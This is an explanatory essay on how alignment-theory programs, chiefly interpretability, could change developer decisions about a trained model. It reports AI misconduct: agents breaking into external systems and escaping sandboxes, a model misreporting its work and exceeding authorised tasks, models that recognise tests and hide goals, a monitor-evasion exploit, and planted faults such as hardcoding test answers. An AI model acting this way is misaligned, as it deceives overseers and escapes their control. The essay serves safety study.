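# What five alignment theory programs could tell a developer about a specific trained model

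## Decisions about a trained model and the evidence behind them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of it is empirical, which means that people train a system, watch what it does and adjust the training. Alignment theory is the smaller part that looks for general principles, such as what a network's internal structure implies about its behaviour, or when an idealised agent would let its operators switch it off. Developers of the largest systems could use such principles because they repeatedly have to decide what to do with a particular trained model.

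A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how a neural network turns an input (text, for a language model) into an output. Engineers choose the network's layout, its training data and a loss, which is a score for how badly the network does on that data. A program then sets the weights. It works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In symbols, each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Language models are first trained this way on large bodies of text to predict what comes next. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high reward.

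Training determines what a network does on the training examples, but many different settings of the weights can fit those examples and still behave differently on other inputs. The developer has no source code that would show which kind of network training produced, so the developer mostly runs the model and observes its behaviour.

If a model misbehaves on none of 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the traffic it will get in use, a tester can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. At any higher rate p, the chance of such a clean run, (1 − p)^10,000, is less than 5%. This still leaves room for 30,000 failures in a hundred million requests, and the calculation assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, which is seldom true. Attackers search for inputs that testers missed, and an agent (a model that works through a task by itself with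 tools such as a browser or a command line) can be hours into a job before it meets the situation that matters. In July 2026 OpenAI paused access to a model for long-running work because internal use had revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed. It then replayed some of the bad sessions under a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones that still got through to be of low severity.

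### The choices open to a developer

During training, a developer can let the run continue, stop it, change the data or the reward, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Rolling back may not undo all the effects of a model that turns out badly, because it may already have written training data for other models or graded their answers. For this reason, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines include a way to trace every such use, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report.

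After training, the developer can release the model, release it with limits, or hold it back. Limits can mean serving fewer users, refusing more kinds of requests, or adding a monitoring system that can stop the model mid-task. The company's own staff usually use the model before release, which carries its own risks because the model may have access to internal code and infrastructure. OpenAI now treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

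### What developers consult

Most of the evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which testers give the model tasks and score what it does. Red-teaming is a behavioural test in which people or other models try to make the model fail, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

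Monitoring continues after testing ends. Current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system in which small classifiers inspect the network's internal activity at every token (a word or a piece of one). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the reasoning and the actions together. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes, and estimated that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. Such monitoring works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is about to do, so it may miss a model that leaves its intention to cheat out of its reasoning.

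Safety frameworks are policies in which a company commits in advance to act on certain results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that they set conditions for halting development or deployment and schedule tests during training and before and after deployment. Under the framework announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

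These thresholds measure what a model can do and much less of what it is inclined to do, which is where most alignment theory would contribute. They also bind a company only as long as it keeps them. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

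Two kinds of document bring the evidence together. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a model, with the tests it ran and their results. A safety case must also reach a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the requirement to development, so a company would also have to explain why a model is safe enough to train. A theoretical result would fit most naturally in a safety case, as one premise of the argument.

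### Decisions in 2026

OpenAI's August pause followed an accident in July, when agents running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then suspended RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that test results and expert assessments no longer let it rule out the Critical level for Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. The evidence behind the slowdown was therefore one incident and one capability measurement. Before resuming the large run, OpenAI wanted to learn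 more about the model's behavior from smaller training runs and evaluations. It restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI still chose to release the model, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities.

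The argument that this was safe relied partly on baited tests called "honeypots". OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and watched whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task, as the agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* noted that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. The institute stressed that its tests attacked no real-world systems. Both results can be true because the two sets of tests put the model in different situations.

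The September pause began with a training run on 20 September, when a research model that should have been working offline exploited a flaw in the handling of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Over the next 11 days, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and reached the live internet, but that it found no easy route that would also have hidden them from its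 monitors. After repairs, training resumed on 1 October with no internet access. OpenAI also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Nearly everything in that account concerns containment. Stronger containment is a reasonable response to an escape, but it doesn't explain why the model looked for a way out or show whether its successors would. It is also hard for outsiders to check. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*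 (2026).

OpenAI did base its decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on how the model behaved. It had planned to release the model in October but shelved the release in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests: it sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. The model gave up less often when a task became difficult, and this improvement seems to be part of the cause of these problems. Training that makes a model more persistent can also make it less inclined to stop and ask. OpenAI's post of 18 November still listed the model among those it was holding back.

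That decision was in a sense easy, because the model misbehaved in tests often enough for testers to count, and OpenAI acted on the count. If the model had passed, OpenAI would have had to decide how much to rely on that result.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. "Ideally" this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an aspiration because AI models are harder to argue about rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. Several senior managers would review the document, and each could veto the run. The guidelines cover only RL training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They also ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block progress. In December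 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, suggested an industry-wide version in which labs would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would centre on how well people can still monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the proposal leaves open how it would be enforced.

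### When the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) measured it by having models judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from evaluations or real use. The answers were scored by AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of the time, reached 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chat.

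Recognising a test is not a fault in itself, since a model may behave the same way regardless. But if a model can tell tests from real use, 10,000 clean tests bound its failure rate only on inputs that look like tests, and give little evidence about other inputs. Astra's perfect record on the honeypots is what one would expect of a model that respects security boundaries, but also of one that recognised the honeypots as tests, and the record alone cannot distinguish the two.

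Alignment researchers worry most about hidden goals, which are aims that a model pursues but does not show in ordinary testing. Training could produce one because it rewards the behaviour that graders see. A model with some other aim that behaves well whenever a grader might be looking gets the same reward as a model with the intended aim, so the optimisation does not favour the second over the first. How often this happens in practice is disputed, and GPT-6.1 Astra's misreporting is weak evidence either way, because a model can misdescribe its work without any settled aim behind it. Written reasoning might reveal a hidden goal, but a grader that punishes suspicious reasoning may only teach a model to leave that reasoning out. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought.

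Five research programs seek knowledge about models that would not depend on observing them misbehave. Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to find out which computations produce its behaviour, and some of their findings already appear in system cards. Researchers working on heuristic arguments, centred at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, try to estimate from the weights how often a network will fail, including on inputs nobody has sampled. Singular learning theory, which grew out of the statistician Sumio Watanabe's work on Bayesian learning, examines the shape of the loss around the solution training has reached, and what that shape implies about how the data formed the model. The natural abstractions program investigates whether different learners in the same world arrive at the same concepts. If they do, a developer might hope to find familiar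 human concepts inside a model. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, and one of its oldest problems is whether anyone could design a capable agent that accepts correction.

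## When a theoretical result would change a decision

A result is decision-relevant if it would, or should, lead a developer to choose a different action about a particular model. Any of the five programs could produce a true and surprising result that doesn't meet this standard. Whether a result meets it depends as much on the decision as on the result.

### The value of information

Suppose someone must choose between several actions and could first run a free experiment. The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, compares the expected value of choosing now with the expected value of choosing after the experiment. The difference is the value of information:

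Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here a is an available action, e is a possible result, and U(a) measures how good the outcome of action a is. The first term is the expected value of U(a) if the developer chooses the best action after seeing the result. The second is the expected value if the developer chooses the best single action in advance. I. J. Good proved that the difference is never negative, which Frank Ramsey had sketched in the 1920s. The difference is zero if the same action is best whatever the result.

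Philosophers dispute whether the theorem holds in every case. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that it may be false, and that the correct advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. A decision-relevant result could likewise be defined as one that your act depends on. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) apply the same idea to a firm that runs an AI agent. They prove that a finding has no value exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding.

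Suppose a developer gains 1 unit of value by releasing a model and loses 100 if the model turns out to be unsafe. Holding the model back is worth 0. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, release is worth 1 − 100p on average, which is better than holding back when p is below 1%. The developer's prior probability (the estimate before any new evidence) is 0.5%, so release is worth 0.5 and the developer releases the model.

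Suppose a theorist offers a detector that flags models based on their weights. It flags 80% of unsafe models (its hit rate) and 10% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 100,000 models like this one, 500 would be unsafe and 99,500 safe, so the detector would flag 400 unsafe models and 9,950 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 400 in 10,350 chance of being unsafe, or about 3.9%. This is well above 1%, so the developer now holds a flagged model. Averaged over all 100,000 models, holding the flagged ones avoids a loss of 0.40 per model and gives up about 0.10 by not releasing safe ones, so the detector is worth about 0.30 per model.

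A detector with a 50% hit rate and a 40% false alarm rate would flag 250 unsafe models and 39,800 safe ones. An alarm would raise the probability that a model is unsafe to only about 0.6%. The developer would release the model with or without an alarm, so the detector has no value for this decision, even though its alarms are evidence.

The same result could still matter to a developer with a different prior. Doctors use a version of this calculation, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) traces to Pauker and Kassirer. An imperfect test can change the treatment only if the prior probability falls within a certain range, so there is no point in running it outside that range. With the stakes above, the detector with 80% hits and 10% false alarms can change the decision for priors between about 0.13% and 4.3%. For the one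 with 50% hits and 40% false alarms, the range is only about 0.8% to 1.2%.

These conclusions depend on the 1% threshold, which depends on the stakes. If an unsafe release cost 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1% and the developer would withhold the model at the original prior. Even a clean result from the better detector would leave the probability at about 0.11%, just too high for release. People also don't always act on the thresholds that their own stakes imply. De Rooij and colleagues report that, for one form of tuberculosis, calculations show treatment becomes worthwhile at a 2–3% probability of disease, but most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to establish which decisions depend on a test, and to agree on thresholds, before they build it. A developer who sets the threshold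 after seeing the result can choose one that justifies almost any decision.

### Alarm and reassurance

An alarm is a result that raises the probability that the model is unsafe, and a reassurance is a result that lowers it. An alarm can change the decision of a developer who was about to release the model, but only a reassurance can change the decision of one who was already going to hold it.

For a developer with the same stakes but a 2% prior, release is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the default is to hold. A clean result from a detector justifies release only if it lowers the probability that the model is unsafe to below 1%. Bayes' rule gives the detector accuracy this requires. The odds that a model is unsafe are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. The odds after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how often unsafe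 models give that result divided by how often safe ones do. For a clean result, this ratio is the miss rate divided by the true-negative rate (the share of safe models that the detector clears). The developer starts at odds of 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49, and needs odds below 1 to 99, so the ratio must be below 49/99, or about 0.495.

The detector with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so a clean result justifies release. With 50% hits and 40% false alarms, the ratio is about 0.83, which is too high to justify release. For an alarm, the relevant ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and it must exceed 199/99, or about 2, to stop the developer with the 0.5% prior from releasing the model.

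A detector can do well on one ratio and badly on the other, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Worth at a 0.5% prior (default: release) | Worth at a 2% prior (default: hold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 99% | 60% | 0 | 0.37 |

An alarm is useful when a detector has few false alarms relative to hits, while a clean result is useful when the detector has few misses. The detector with a 30% hit rate misses most unsafe models, but it flags safe ones so rarely that an alarm raises the probability that a model is unsafe from 0.5% to about 13%. Its clean result lowers a 2% prior only to 1.4%. The detector with a 99% hit rate flags most safe models, so its alarms mean little, but for the few models it doesn't flag, the probability falls from 2% to about 0.05%.

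Medical researchers often use fixed cut-offs for these ratios. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of how well charts detect shifts in a series of measurements, counts a ratio above 10 as strong evidence for a condition and one below 0.1 as strong evidence against it. *Clinical classification in low back pain* uses looser cut-offs of 2 and 0.5. These are close to the figures worked out here only because of the stakes and priors in the example.

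A theory can probably justify an alarm more easily than reassurance. One confirmed fault is enough for an alarm, but reassurance requires a method that catches nearly every way the model could be unsafe.

### What a result must satisfy

A theoretical result can change a developer's decision only if it applies to the specific model, is relevant to a safety property, has known error rates, and arrives in time, and if the developer has another option. Each condition is harder to judge in practice than it sounds.

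Suppose a mathematician proves that a network cannot have a hidden goal if its training data covered every relevant kind of situation and training found the best possible solution. Even if the proof is correct, nobody can check either premise for a frontier model. Skyrms gives an example of how a premise can fail. Good's theorem assumes that the experiment does not alter the thing it tests. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses up the match, so the theorem is still true but does not apply to his test.

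A theorem can still be useful when one of its premises is unchecked. For the developer with the 2% prior, the proof rules out the cases in which the model is unsafe and the premises hold. If those cases make up just over half of the 2%, the remaining risk falls below 1% and the developer can release. So the developer has to estimate how likely the premises are to hold if the model is unsafe. If hidden goals mostly arise where the data has gaps, the theorem rules out only cases that were already unlikely.

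A result can also concern a version of the system that nobody will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert red-teaming to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The institute's finding was accurate, and OpenAI acted on it, but it did not settle whether the released system was safe. Results computed from a model's weights also may not apply to the released model if training continues after the measurement.

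Much good science doesn't meet the requirement that a result bear on a safety property. A complete account of how a network adds two-digit numbers would barely change a developer's estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe. An accurate measure of how readily a model recognises that it is being tested is harder to classify. It bears on safety only by affecting how much a developer should trust a clean test record, so it is no use to a developer who isn't relying on any tests.

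Researchers usually learn a detector's error rates by testing it on planted faults, which they deliberately train into a model so that the right answer is known. Nobody knows how well those rates carry over to faults that arise unplanned. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10% and the developer knows only that the hit rate is between 40% and 90%. If the probability of a fault starts at 2%, a clean result lowers it to somewhere between 0.2% and 1.3%, a range that includes the 1% line. Good's theorem, the usual guarantee that free information cannot hurt, doesn't necessarily apply here either. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise probabilities, under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. If the developer trains the model against the detector, the training also favours whatever the detector misses, so the old hit rate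 no longer applies.

A theoretical result can arrive too late to affect a decision, or go out of date. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A method that needs a month of computation would miss that window. Zhang and Esposito studied 2,611 scored job interviews conducted by an AI agent, and found that its reliability changed even between the firm's logged updates. They estimate that after about five weeks the uncertainty from this drift grows as large as the biggest change they saw from an update, though they call this figure imprecise. A result that depends only on a model's weights should stay valid longer, because the weights stay fixed after training unless someone changes them, while the tools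 and users around the model do change.

A developer can respond to a result about one model by holding that model back. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, accepting what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "costly delays" in an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A theorem showing that all models trained by current methods are equally likely to be unsafe would be harder to act on, because it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. It would matter only to a developer who was willing to stop or who had another training method to switch to. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI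 safely.

### Results about a training method

A theoretical result can also influence decisions indirectly, by changing which training method a developer chooses for all its models. For example, OpenAI's rule that automated graders must not see a model's chain of thought rests on an argument about what training does to written reasoning, and the rule affects every model trained under it. Product evaluations can also inform decisions indirectly. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on testing AI products, argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decisions but that not every one has to determine a launch. An evaluation of a coding agent's debugging, for instance, may just help developers find and fix a weakness.

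The value-of-information calculation covers this case if the actions are training methods. Suppose theory showed that a different method produced unsafe models 0.3% of the time instead of 0.5%, but made each model worth 0.05 less. With the earlier stakes, switching would gain 0.15 per model. That is half the value of the detector with an 80% hit rate, and the developer would not have to run anything at release.

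By the usual standards of statistical power, researchers would have to train more than 15,000 models with each method to confirm the difference by experiment, and they would have to reliably identify the unsafe ones. Nobody will do this with frontier models. The evidence would have to come from small networks or from an argument about how training works, and theory may have its best chance of being useful here. The conditions above still apply, except that the result must now concern the models that the developer is going to train. The drawback is that hardly anyone could later identify a particular release that the theory had changed.

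### The standard case and the six questions

The standard case, used for all five programs, is a model that passes its safety tests and shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. The developer must then decide whether to release, restrict, retrain or hold it. Similar situations already occur. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

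A model's ability to recognize tests weakens the evidence from a clean record much sooner than the evidence from a failed test. This example assumes that an unsafe model behaves well whenever it recognizes the tests, that the tests otherwise catch it 80% of the time, and that a safe model fails them 10% of the time. For the developer with the 2% prior, a clean record stops justifying release once the chance that an unsafe model recognizes the tests exceeds about 31%. For the developer with the 0.5% prior, a failed test still reverses the decision until that chance reaches about 75%. A failed test would be weaker evidence if recognition also made safe models fail, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that its simulated actions have no consequences.

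It is unclear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, included the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the model's written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, 24% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because the comparison is observational and models may notice a test more easily when the danger is blatant. In one episode, the model suspected that it was in a simulated evaluation where the right move might be to refuse, but it decided that it was probably meant to do the task, and went ahead. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. But models may also recognise tests without saying so. According to Kumari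 in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that its models may do this more consistently than researchers believe.

Better tests can also reduce how much a theoretical result adds. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took anonymised conversations from an earlier model's real use and had a new model write the next reply. This gave informative estimates of how often the new model would misbehave after release. The rate at which the model thought it was being tested was also much closer to the rate in real traffic than it was in traditional evaluations. The prior for a theoretical result should be the probability a developer assigns after running tests like these.

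A weak result can be useful in the standard case because the developer has four possible actions. Suppose that a restricted release earns half as much as a full one and does a tenth of the harm. It then beats full release once the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds about 0.56%. An alarm from the detector with 50% hits and 40% false alarms raised that probability from 0.5% to 0.62%, so it now moves the developer from full to restricted release. The detector is worth only about 0.025.

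The same checklist of six questions applies to every program. Is the property

1. defined,
2. computed on small networks,
3. computed on frontier-size models,
4. checked on models with known faults,
5. reported in a real decision,
6. and shown to have changed one?

A property counts as defined if two researchers with the same model would agree on what they were trying to compute. Success on small networks shows that the definition works in practice, but a result can apply to the developer's own model only if the computation runs at frontier size. Researchers can measure a method's error rate by testing it on models with planted faults, where they already know the right answers. Without such tests, a frontier-scale measurement is hard to use, because the developer does not know how often it is wrong.

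The last two questions are easy to confuse because a developer can report a theoretical measurement in a system card after it has already made its decision. Zhang and Esposito face a similar difficulty with their interviewing agent, which improved over five months of evaluation. They do not claim that the evaluation caused the improvement, because they have no unevaluated version of the agent for comparison. A developer who wanted to answer the sixth question could write down, before seeing the result, what it would do without it.

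## Finding faults from a model's internals with interpretability

A developer who doubts a model's test results can examine the numbers the network computed while producing them. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. A developer who has the weights can save all of these vectors, or change one partway through and see how the output changes. But the vectors are hard to interpret, because each may have thousands of entries and a single entry seldom matches anything people have a word for.

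Interpretability researchers therefore mostly look for directions, meaning weighted combinations of the entries. Networks seem to encode many concepts this way, so activations on French text, for example, lie further along some direction than activations on English text. The several methods for finding these directions differ mainly in whether researchers have to know beforehand what to look for.

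### How the tools work

A linear probe finds a direction for a property that people can already label. Researchers collect texts that have the property and texts that don't, run the model on all of them, and save an activation vector x from a middle layer each time. They then fit a vector of weights w and an offset b so that the score

σ(w · x + b)

is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On a new text, a score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. Probes cost almost nothing to run because the model has already computed x. But a probe can exploit any difference between the two groups. If the deceptive examples in the training set happen to be longer than the honest ones, the probe may end up detecting length.

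A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It turns x into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation from only a few features. Each feature corresponds to one direction, a column of W_d. Researchers guess a name for each feature from the texts on which it is most active, often with a language model's help. The reconstruction is imperfect, and the features don't capture whatever is left in the error.

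Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. Researchers replace an activation x with x + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the size of the change. One way to get v is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one that announces a fictional scenario and one that announces a real one, and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's. A negative α suppresses the concept, and a related operation called ablation deletes only the part of x that lies along v. If behaviour changes in the expected way, the direction is not merely correlated with the concept. However, a large enough change will damage any model, so these experiments need a comparison with random directions.

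Circuit tracing follows a model's computation from input to output. Researchers train a set of sparse, readable features to imitate what the network's layers compute. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the strongest contributions as a graph. In a 2025 Anthropic demonstration, a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. Each graph explains the model's answer to only one prompt, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

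The newest tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a description of an activation vector, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector, but it can still include invented details that do not harm the reconstruction. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations indicated a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention that belief.

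### Audits of models with planted faults

Each of these tools can produce a plausible but wrong story about a model, so researchers test them on models in which they have planted a fault. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The goal they planted was to please reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. They taught a model that reward models have odd biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They then trained it to cater to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

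Four teams tried to find the model's hidden goal, and three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and they used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, prompting attacks and searches through the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. This is good evidence that access to the weights and training data helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does, because the training data included documents about the biases and a team could find most of the answer by searching for them. A developer always has its own training data, but in a real case no document in it would describe the model's hidden goal.

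Four teams are also a small sample, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. Further training taught each model not to confess, either by showing it evasive answers or by showing it evasive answers and penalising confessions.

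The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a second model wrote a varied set of text openings, the target model continued them outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. The tool used no activations.

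Tools that used internal activity helped only on the easiest models, those trained on documents and then shown evasive answers. On these, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. When the training also penalised confessions, the agent scored 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

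Part of the shortfall came from how the agent used the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed up on it. In another case, the evidence helped. The agent found a model's hidden scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the two best prompting tools.

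The bigger problem for a developer is that Sheshadri and colleagues measured only how often the agent found a planted behaviour. Every model had one and every run ended in ten guesses, so the agent would return ten guesses about a sound model too. The experiments therefore give no false-alarm rate, which a developer needs to judge how far to trust an alarm. The planted faults may also make the internal tools look better than they are. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, whereas a fault that emerged gradually over a long training run might be spread more thinly.

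### Internal evidence in release assessments

Anthropic began publishing interpretability results about its own models at release before these comparisons existed. Its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a case very close to the standard one. The model took no misaligned action in 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, but it remarked more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test.

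To find out whether the suspicion explained the good behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions that seemed related to it, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from contrasting prompts. Suppressing each of them made the model voice suspicion less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in most cases on fewer than 5% of the scenarios and at worst on 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features just as strongly reduced the voiced suspicion less and led to no misaligned actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the same scenarios with nothing suppressed.

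The effect of suppression depended heavily on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression than the final version, and in some cases it then misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model's improvement during training was partly genuine and partly due to its growing recognition of tests.

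This is one of the few experiments that address the standard case directly, but it is better at warning of a problem than at measuring its size. The highest of 14 results will tend to overstate the true effect, and the researchers chose the steering strength by hand, aiming for the largest effect that left the model coherent. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have impaired its reasoning. Four features strengthened most on these tests during training, but their activity only weakly predicted which unsteered runs would go wrong, so they account for a small part of the model's behaviour.

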